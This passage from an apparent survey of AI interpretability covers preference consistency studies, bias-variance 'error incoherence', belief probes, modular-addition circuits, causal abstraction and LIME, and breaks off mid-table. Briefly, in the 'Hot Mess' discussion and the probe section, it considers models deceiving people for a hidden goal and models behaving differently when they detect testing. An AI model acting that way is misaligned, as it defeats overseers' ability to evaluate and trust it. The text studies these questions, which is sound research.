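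Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that a real system of values should also extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. In an invented example, the better versions might describe a polluted lake recovering slightly, mostly or completely. A model that prefers a partly restored lake to some other outcome should prefer a fully restored one at least as often.

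When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. But across 16 model configurations, 40.5 per cent of the seven-step curves fell at least once as the outcome improved. An outcome's position on the seven-step ladder still helped to predict choices the researchers had held back, so the models were not choosing at random.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
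|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 74% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, with reasoning | 58% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 25% | 86% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and the largest was not the most consistent. The middle column counts every curve that never falls, including flat ones, so a model that always chose the unrelated outcome would score 100 per cent. Opus 4.6 had the most curves that never fell, but also the fewest with a significant trend, and its average curve was nearly flat. A tiny dip counts as a failure, so a version of GLM-4.5 without any chat training passed on only 10 per cent of curves, although they rose almost smoothly. Flat curves can't explain every good result,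 since the ordinary GLM-4.5 did well on both measures, but the test probably overstates some of the differences between models.

The differences between subjects are harder to dismiss. With reasoning on, 89 per cent of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 39 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, a single set of utilities may be a good idealisation for some subjects and a poor one for others.

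Goals are also supposed to explain what a system does outside questionnaires. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know about the promise compared the results.

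| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better or worse work, but their own preferences made no measurable difference to its quality. One explanation is that the fitted utilities describe how models answer one kind of question and are not goals. Another is that the models did not believe the promise. On the intentional stance, a desire leads to action only when combined with a belief that the action will help, and a sentence in a prompt about an unnamed sponsor is weak grounds for that belief. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, so the models were not ignoring the promises altogether, but training to avoid harm could produce that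 effect without the models weighing outcomes. A test in which the model could see that good work brought about the outcome would separate these explanations better.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

When a system fails to do what its supposed goal requires, its errors may be the same every time or differ from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind dominates in language models. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average squared error:

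error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. If the right score is 1 and four runs score 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, the average is 0.8. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.12, so the total error is 0.16. The researchers call the share due to variance "error-incoherence", which here is 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. A model that scored 0.6 every time would have the same total error, but all of it would come from bias, so its error-incoherence would be 0.

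They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. For the multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and for the software repairs they recorded which automated tests each repair passed.

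Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so this might only show that hard questions produce scattered errors. The researchers therefore split the runs on each science question and software task at the median length. The longer runs were more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for most models, so allowing more reasoning doesn't have the same effect as a model happening to reason for longer. Averaging several attempts also reduced incoherence. Averaging four would cut the variance in the example from 0.12 to 0.03 and leave the bias unchanged, which lowers the share to 0.43.

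The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions consistency stayed about the same or fell slightly. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also includes an older survey in which one group ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but only eleven people did the ranking.

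### A noise term or a different goal

The split matters for choosing a level of explanation. If the train assistant usually books a suitable train but occasionally picks one at random, its errors are mostly variance. As with the bars with 25 per cent noise, it is then fair to say that the assistant tries to get the traveller there by noon, with some noise. The noise term should grow with the length of the task. If the assistant books the 11:40 every time and the traveller arrives late, noise can't explain the error, and the account of the assistant's goal or abilities has to change.

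Bias alone doesn't show whether to change the goal or the belief attributed to the assistant. It may be misreading the timetable, or it may be choosing the cheapest fare. Changing the prices would distinguish the two, because an assistant that wants cheap tickets will switch trains when another becomes cheaper. Even then, the fault may lie in training. Hägele and colleagues distinguish between a model that departs from its training objective and one that follows an objective its designers specified badly.

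The worked examples in the prompt may also explain some of the variance. For the multiple-choice questions, the 30 runs used ten sets of examples, with three runs for each set. If a model's answer depends on which set it was given, the difference adds to the measured variance, but a rule that takes the examples into account could predict it. Comparing the variance within each set with the variance between sets would show how much of the variance a noise term should cover.

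The software measure also depends on how often a model succeeds. If a model passes a test in a share *p* of its runs, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to 1 − *p*. The share due to variance is therefore *p*, so it is 0.9 for a test passed nine times in ten and 0.1 for a test passed once in ten. When two models differ in how often they succeed, a difference in error-incoherence may therefore be weak evidence about their goals. This problem affects the comparison of long and short runs less, because their overall scores were similar.

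### Disputes over the word "incoherence"

Soon after the paper came out, several critics objected to calling the measure "incoherence". In everyday use, an incoherent agent undermines itself, whereas the measure only describes how much of a model's error comes from variance rather than bias. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent despite being nearly perfect, and a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. Randomness can even be the best policy, as in rock, paper, scissors, where players should vary their choices to avoid being predictable.

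They also complained that the abstract emphasised the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, although incoherence had stayed level or fallen in most comparisons by size. The small transformers missed their target because they lacked ability, so their bias was not evidence of wrong goals. The critics also thought that none of the experiments justified predictions about AI far more capable than people.

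Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They said the accompanying blog post was hasty and overstated what the results meant for safety, and they changed the wording to "error incoherence". Their summary now describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and the effect of longer reasoning as the most robust finding. They kept their main argument, replying that a model that deceives people in pursuit of a hidden goal would make consistent errors, which would show up as bias. They argued that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any wrong goal it pursues is unlikely to last from one run to the next.

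That reply works only if the hidden goal could affect the answers on these tests. A deceptive model might answer science questions honestly and make only ordinary, scattered mistakes. The results are good evidence about how these models fail on tasks with a known right answer, but weak evidence about goals that don't affect how the models do those tasks.

### Looking inside for beliefs

Some researchers look for internal states that work like beliefs, desires or intentions, instead of inferring goals from behaviour. To find beliefs, they commonly train a probe to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations. A successful probe is not enough for Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who count a state as a belief only if it is usually accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, works the same way across subjects, and helps produce the output.

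Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this search starts at the wrong level. Levinstein and Herrmann found that one early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later probes did better, but a probe that separates true from false sentences might be detecting what most people believe, or what sounds reasonable, because these largely coincide with the truth in the training examples.

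Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem for intentions. When a model writes a couplet, researchers can find a state that represents the planned rhyme. A second rhyme also influences the line, which the philosopher Iwan Williams takes as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan as a person would be. But people often choose a plan partly because it leaves another available. The same finding can therefore fit either a half-formed intention or a sensible fallback. Observing what the model does when the first plan fails would help to decide between them.

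Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with biology. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, and researchers who applied electrical signals to electric fish found the mechanism that filters prey signals only after watching the fish hunt. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the training before looking for mechanisms. They cite as an example a study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for opinions on topics such as single-use plastics and also recorded what the models chose to do. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted after debate, persuasion or reading.

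The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein reply, in effect, that the advantages are the other way round. Researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but they can inspect and change every internal value of a model. Behaviour is also unreliable evidence if a model detects that it is being tested and acts differently, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

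### Belief or mere acceptance

Friedman and Duede's best argument against probes rests on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptances guide action and have to be fairly consistent with one another, so a state could meet most of the conditions for belief and still be an acceptance. Unlike beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, acceptances also depend on what is at stake.

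If the train assistant plans on the basis that the 9:15 will run, its behaviour can help to show whether it believes this. The assistant is responding to evidence if it changes the plan because of a cancellation notice. A change made only because the user has a more important appointment looks like acceptance rather than belief.

An ordinary belief can produce the same change. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the 9:15 will run, and an earlier train costs £10 more. If missing the appointment would cost £100, the expected loss from waiting is £5, so the assistant should wait. If it would cost £1,000, the expected loss is £50, so the assistant should take the earlier train, even though its belief hasn't changed. A behavioural test therefore needs many combinations of prices and stakes to see whether one probability explains all the choices. If none does, acceptance becomes more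 plausible, although an assistant that was simply inconsistent would produce much the same results.

Probing for "the 9:15 will run" would not distinguish belief from acceptance either, because the probe could succeed in both cases. But researchers can look for a state that changes with the evidence and stays fixed when only the stakes change, then test it with an interchange intervention. They would replace the state's value with its value from a conversation that includes a cancellation notice. If the assistant uses the state as a belief, it should change both its booking and its answer about whether the 9:15 will be crowded. If only the booking changes, the state is more like an assumption made for planning.

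This experiment needs both the internal access that Goldstein and Levinstein value and the contrast between evidence and stakes, which comes from thinking about behaviour. Friedman and Duede are right that a probe trained on true and false sentences is too imprecise for this purpose. Their argument is weaker against interventions, which can distinguish between two accounts that predict the same booking.

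## Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

When several explanations of a network match its behaviour and pass the usual intervention tests, researchers need other grounds for choosing between them. The best-studied case is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number called the modulus. Researchers often use a modulus of 59, so the numbers run from 0 to 58 and 30 + 40 = 11.

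Small networks can learn this task perfectly, so "it adds modulo 59" has complete behavioural fidelity. There is much less agreement about the algorithm.

### Clocks and pizzas

The networks usually learn to place the numbers around a circle. For a modulus of 12, the simplest circle looks like a clock face, with neighbouring numbers 30 degrees apart. The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described, adds the angles of the two inputs and outputs the number at the resulting angle.

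*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second algorithm, which works inside the circle. It finds the midpoint between the two inputs' positions. The midpoint's angle from the centre is either halfway between the inputs' angles or directly opposite, so doubling it gives the same total angle as the clock. The table shows both algorithms for four pairs that sum to 4.

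| Pair | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 60° and 60° | 120° | 60° | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 30° and 90° | 120° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 6 + 10 | 180° and 300° | 480°, the same as 120° | 240° | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | 150° and 330° | 480°, the same as 120° | None | 0 |

All the midpoints for an answer of 4 lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other answers has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The algorithm fails on numbers directly opposite each other because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 5 + 11, 0 + 6 and 1 + 7 have different sums but the same midpoint. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers are still hard to add correctly.

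The two algorithms give each candidate answer *c* these scores, where *w* is the angle between one number and the next:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For the right answer, the clock's score is always 1, while the pizza's score is the distance in the last column of the table. The pizza algorithm's advantage is that it needs simpler parts. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary units can compute because |*n*| = max(0, *n*) + max(0, −*n*).

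Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers to tell the algorithms apart. One had ordinary learned attention, and the other had fixed attention that was equal for all positions. In the fixed-attention network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs. On a scale from 0 (distance determines the score) to 1 (distance is irrelevant), the fixed-attention network was at 0.17 and the other at 0.85.

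They also measured how the scores change when either input's position shifts slightly. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two positions, so shifting one should have the same effect as shifting the other. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effects generally differ. The similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the other network.

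Each network used several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. Accuracy fell to 33 per cent overall and to zero for pairs of inputs certain distances apart. With three circles, it rose to 91 per cent, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with learned attention was right on every pair with three circles.

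### One abstract algorithm

If networks trained on the same data learn unrelated algorithms, researchers can't expect findings about one network to hold for the next. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

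The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factor greater than 1, such as 12 = 3 × 4. The remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 then determine the answer. For 5 + 11, dividing by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 2, which add up to 1 (modulo 3), so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing by 4 leaves 1 and 3, which add up to 0 (modulo 4), so the answer must be 0, 4 or 8. Only 4 is in both lists, so 5 + 11 = 4 (modulo 12).

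A modulus of 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but according to McCracken and colleagues the networks do something similar. Each neuron's activity rises and falls in a wave around one circle, so the neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle. This group serves the same purpose as the list 1, 4, 7, 10. Another circle has the numbers in a different order, which gives a different group, and after a few circles only the right answer is in every group.

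The researchers also calculated how many circles this takes. If a network uses *m* randomly chosen circles for a modulus *n*, and

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other answer by more than a fraction δ of its own score. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five circles are enough for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900. The number of circles in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether researchers had classed the design as a clock or a pizza or it had no attention at all.

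*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from largely the same group, casts doubt on the clock itself. It examines the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as typical examples, grouping together all the neurons that use the same circle. A clock should place every pair of inputs on the edge of a circle. In both networks the pairs instead filled a disc, as the midpoints of the pizza algorithm do, and two coordinates captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. The only design that differed received the two numbers side by side, without adding their positions first. It needed four coordinates, and its pairs formed a doughnut shape.

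Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. But the shared disc alone doesn't explain why the two networks' final scores depend so differently on the distance between the inputs.

### Whether the difference is a detail

The remainder account is an abstraction because it leaves out how a neuron gets its wave, and it could be entirely true of both networks. Of these accounts, it also best explains why the networks use several circles and why a much larger modulus needs only a few more circles.

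An explanation that leaves out the difference between the clock and the pizza can't predict which sums a network will get wrong more often if it loses a circle. If the network uses the clock, the distance between the inputs shouldn't matter, but if it uses the pizza, accuracy should fall most for nearly opposite numbers. We can therefore ignore the difference when we explain an intact network's right answers, but we need it to explain errors.

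An interchange intervention could also distinguish the clock explanation from the pizza explanation. On the twelve-hour clock, take 1 + 3 as the base and 5 + 11 as the source. Both sums are 4, so replacing the base's total angle with the source's should change nothing in a clock network. In a pizza network with one circle, replacing the base's midpoint with the source's would move it to the centre, and no answer would get any support. Researchers would have to isolate one circle first, since the others could hide the effect.

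### Thousands of accounts of one small network

The clock and the pizza can at least be told apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a very small network pass the standard tests with perfect scores. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

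There are many ways to build this function from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. A complete account has to specify the steps and locate them in the network.

The researchers tried two common strategies. For the first, they listed all 85 circuits that compute the function on their own. They then looked for consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. For the second, they started with candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each step under interchange interventions. They tested only two of the 56 possible algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

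These totals make the accounts seem to disagree more than they do. If a circuit allows nine independent choices, each between two readings of a neuron, those choices alone produce 512 accounts, many of them nearly identical. The function also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so the tests have few chances to rule out an account. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of accounts fell, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions.

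The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues question choosing the smallest circuit as a way to decide, because they doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

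### When the map does the work

In these searches, each step of an algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. The definition of causal abstraction allows much freer maps between a network and an algorithm. Denis Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no restriction on the map, a network implements every algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

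- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem holds because the map itself can compute the algorithm. Different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and assign the values the algorithm would have at that point. After an intervention, the map can choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. A perfect modular adder with enough layers would then implement both the clock and pizza algorithms, regardless of what its neurons do.

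Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks instead of the usual rotations. In one test, on the same-relation task, the match to the obvious algorithm became much worse in the third layer when they used rotations. That would normally suggest that the layer no longer contains the algorithm's variables. With the more flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80 per cent.

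For the earlier task of completing a sentence with the right name, the algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps reached a 100 per cent match on untrained Pythia language models of every size tested. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after full training, so in practice a perfect match doesn't require the theorem's last assumption.

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem decades earlier. They argued that if running a program only means passing through states that can be paired with the program's states, almost anything runs almost any program. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures, and someone could label each temperature as a step in a calculation. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation needs separate parts whose causes and effects mirror the program's, including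 what would happen with other inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the new theorem strengthens the old argument, because it applies even when the match must hold under interventions.

They nevertheless accept unrestricted causal abstraction as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm. A map that meets this definition shows, at least in principle, how to control the network by changing the algorithm's variables. But they hold that not every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, which leaves open what else an explanation needs.

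### Allowing only simple maps

The most common answer is to permit only linear maps, such as rotations. This is partly for convenience and partly because each unit in a network starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information stored in a linear form. Information that only a complicated map can recover may be of no use to the network.

The results on Pythia partly support this. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. A flexible map with eight layers matched the model almost perfectly from the beginning, but linear maps came close to this only once the model was fully trained. The linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. The linear scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy,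 so even these maps may have learned some of the task themselves.

A fixed limit on the map's complexity can also exclude real variables, because some small networks store information non-linearly. One could allow more complicated maps and penalise their complexity, as description length penalises exceptions, but nobody has found a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Researchers who used probes had the same debate and never settled it.

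Restricting maps to simple ones is a reasonable defence against the triviality theorem, but it still leaves many explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, without a rotation, and found 159 perfect matches.

### Comparing families of accounts

Researchers could instead accept that a network has many equivalent explanations and ask whether two networks share them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Its method can compare two networks without specifying the algorithm either one uses.

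The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If the two networks work differently, a variant should resemble its own original more than it resembles the other network. The score, called congruity, is 0 when this always happens and 1 when it happens only as often as chance predicts.

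Sun and Toneva tested the method on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two detect duplicates by counting. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with the names. Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

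The intermediate score of 0.43 shows that "the same algorithm" can be a matter of degree. Sorting in ascending order and sorting in descending order are different programs but the same general approach, much as the clock and the pizza might be two ways of combining remainders. Sun and Toneva's method still relies on linear transformations, and they need to know which parts of a network matter before they can make variants. The method also only compares networks with each other, so it doesn't help decide which of two accounts describes a single network.

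### Letting new cases decide

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction provides if the goal were only to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one system at one moment. They say people almost always want more, partly because researchers usually have only small samples to work from. People also want to predict how a system will behave after further training, and most tasks are too open-ended and vaguely defined for any list of examples to cover.

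Suppose a child solves the same-relation task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. The same method should work for arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. For a network, this prediction depends on how the network stores the algorithm's variables. If it uses the same internal states for arrows as for faces, the explanation also applies to arrows. A map from internal states to variables that is tailored to the faces gives no reason to expect this.

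The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues failed a test of this kind. Interchange intervention accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the sentences used to fit the map. The perfect scores on untrained models also came from held-out sentences, but those sentences used familiar names. So to expose a trivial map, the new cases have to differ from the old ones in some respect that the algorithm treats as irrelevant. A fresh sample of the same kind of input isn't enough.

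In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such changes to test whether known algorithms help predict when a model will be right. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model five tasks, then altered the questions in ten ways that left the right method unchanged. One was the change of currency in the price task.

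Their most successful method takes the model's internal value for one of the algorithm's variables on a new question and copies it into the model's runs on other questions, which the model is known to answer correctly. It then checks whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. If they do, the model is probably using its usual method on the new question, and its answer is probably right.

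For five of the ten alterations, the table compares this method with one that uses the model's confidence in its answer and one that uses a probe trained to recognise right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. Each figure is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would get 0.50. For confidence, the table gives the best of the versions tested.

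| Altered questions | Confidence | Probe | Interventions on the algorithm's variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Sentences with names, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Factual questions in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Factual questions with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

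The interventions gave the best predictions for eight of the ten alterations and improved on the earlier methods by about 14 per cent on average. The probe had done better on price questions in the original format, at 0.96 against 0.91. It had apparently learned signs of a right answer that went with that format, and these stopped working when the currency changed.

Huang and colleagues propose using such predictions to choose between accounts that do equally well under interchange interventions. The two kinds of test usually agreed, but some variables in early layers strongly affected the output and yet predicted success on altered questions poorly. The researchers suspect that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. The predictions therefore help in choosing an explanation, because a variable can pass an interchange intervention and still have little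 to do with why the model fails.

### When the simpler account wins

The gains were largest on the tasks with prices and names, where researchers knew a short algorithm and the alterations changed only the surface of the questions. They were smaller when the model mainly had to recall facts. For multiple-choice questions in their original form, the model's confidence was a slightly better guide than the interventions (0.81 against 0.79). Those questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their format, so the "algorithm" described only how the model picks an option.

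These experiments did not compare a simple algorithm with a longer one that includes exceptions. As with the network that confused smiles and smirks, the longer account should predict new cases better only if researchers have identified the exceptions correctly. For the invented adder, a rule that identifies the digits after which the network drops the carry will predict new sums better than "it adds", but a rule based on a coincidence among the first few mistakes will probably predict them worse.

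The choice of new cases also affects the result. "It adds" is wrong on one pair in 33 overall, but on one in 15 if every new sum carries, so a correct rule about carries becomes more useful. Widening the network to take three-digit numbers would be a harder test. If the network has a general method of carrying, "it adds" may predict most of its new answers. If it relies on separate rules for particular ranges, "it adds" could fail on most sums outside those ranges, and the list of rules would better predict where the failures begin.

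## When a simplified explanation is good enough, and for whom

The explanation "it adds" may be good enough for a shopkeeper who only adds two-digit prices, although it is false for 300 pairs of numbers. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who accepts a partly false explanation has understood anything.

Much of the disagreement concerns methods that explain one AI system by building a second, simpler one. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. To explain a single decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input and records the system's decision on each. It then fits a linear formula to those decisions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original input. The user sees which features count most in the formula.

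Suppose a lender's network approves a loan when the applicant's income exceeds a quarter of the square of their debts, both in thousands of pounds. It rejects someone with an income of 24 and debts of 10, because 10²/4 = 25. Near that applicant, each extra thousand of debt raises the required income by about five thousand, so a good linear approximation is

required income = 5 × debts − 25.

For debts of 9, the formula gives a minimum income of 20 and the network requires 20.25. For debts of 20, the formula gives 75 and the network requires 100, so the formula wrongly predicts approval for someone with an income of 80. The formula also misdescribes how the network calculates, because the formula contains no squares.

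### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends such methods against the charge that they only rationalise decisions. Critics argue that an explanation gives little understanding if it computes something different from the original system and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts that LIME's formulas have both faults, but replies that respected scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. A more accurate equation adds corrections for the interactions:

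*PV*/(*nRT*) = 1 + *B*(*n*/*V*) + *C*(*n*/*V*)² + …

Here *B* and *C* depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas *n*/*V* is small, so the corrections nearly vanish. A physicist can therefore use the false assumption to learn something true, that interactions hardly matter under these conditions.

Fleisher names three signs that a falsehood is an idealisation rather than a mistake. It makes the model simple enough to grasp, it sets factors to zero to show that they make no difference, or it leaves out real influences so that one causal pattern stands out. A model of vampire bats, which feed companions that have failed to find food, shows the third sign. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes it easier to see how sharing food benefits bats in the long run. Fleisher finds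 all three signs in LIME, which uses simple formulas, gives minor features no weight, and concentrates on small changes of the kind an applicant might make.

A good example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME highlighted the snow, because the wolves in the training photographs were usually standing in snow. This showed developers why the classifier would fail on other photographs, even though the classifier did not use the linear formula that LIME fitted to it.

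This refutes the claim that an approximation can never give understanding, but it doesn't show that LIME's approximations usually do. Physicists have independent evidence that they can ignore interactions in a thin gas, whereas someone using LIME often has only the approximation itself as evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may still be rare. He also concedes that LIME can pick out different features for the same decision than SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a decision among the features. And he thinks lenders owe a rejected applicant the true reason.

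### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that simplified explanations of black box models "must be wrong", because one that matched the original perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, so she thinks people can't trust either model. This is not her best argument, since anyone with access to both models can check whether they agree on a particular case.

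A harder problem is that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. In American data, age and record correlate with race, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce most of the predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica's linear approximation of COMPAS depended on race, but that doesn't show that COMPAS does. An explanation that includes race and one that uses only age and record may make the same predictions about everyone in the data, but only the first implies that changing someone's race alone could change their score.

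For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. One of her examples predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of three conditions holds:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

A model that uses only age, sex and criminal record is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of forms for the simpler model.

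Where an adequate interpretable model exists, there is little reason to settle for an approximate explanation of a more complicated model. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful variables. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many real problems have no adequate interpretable model, and reports an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average. *No silver bullet* adds that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Nobody can replace a large language model with a few rules, so its users still need a way to judge approximate explanations.

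### Telling an idealisation from a deception

Sullivan (2024) proposes a test in *SIDEs*, contrasting the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption later had to be dropped. Both models contain falsehoods, so something else must explain why only the gas law was acceptable.

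Her test covers the purpose of an explanation, the scientific practice that justifies its distortions, the rules it should pass, and what its users take it to mean. For the practice, she uses minimalist idealisation, which distorts only things that make no difference to the result. She considers three possible rules:

| Rule | What it requires |
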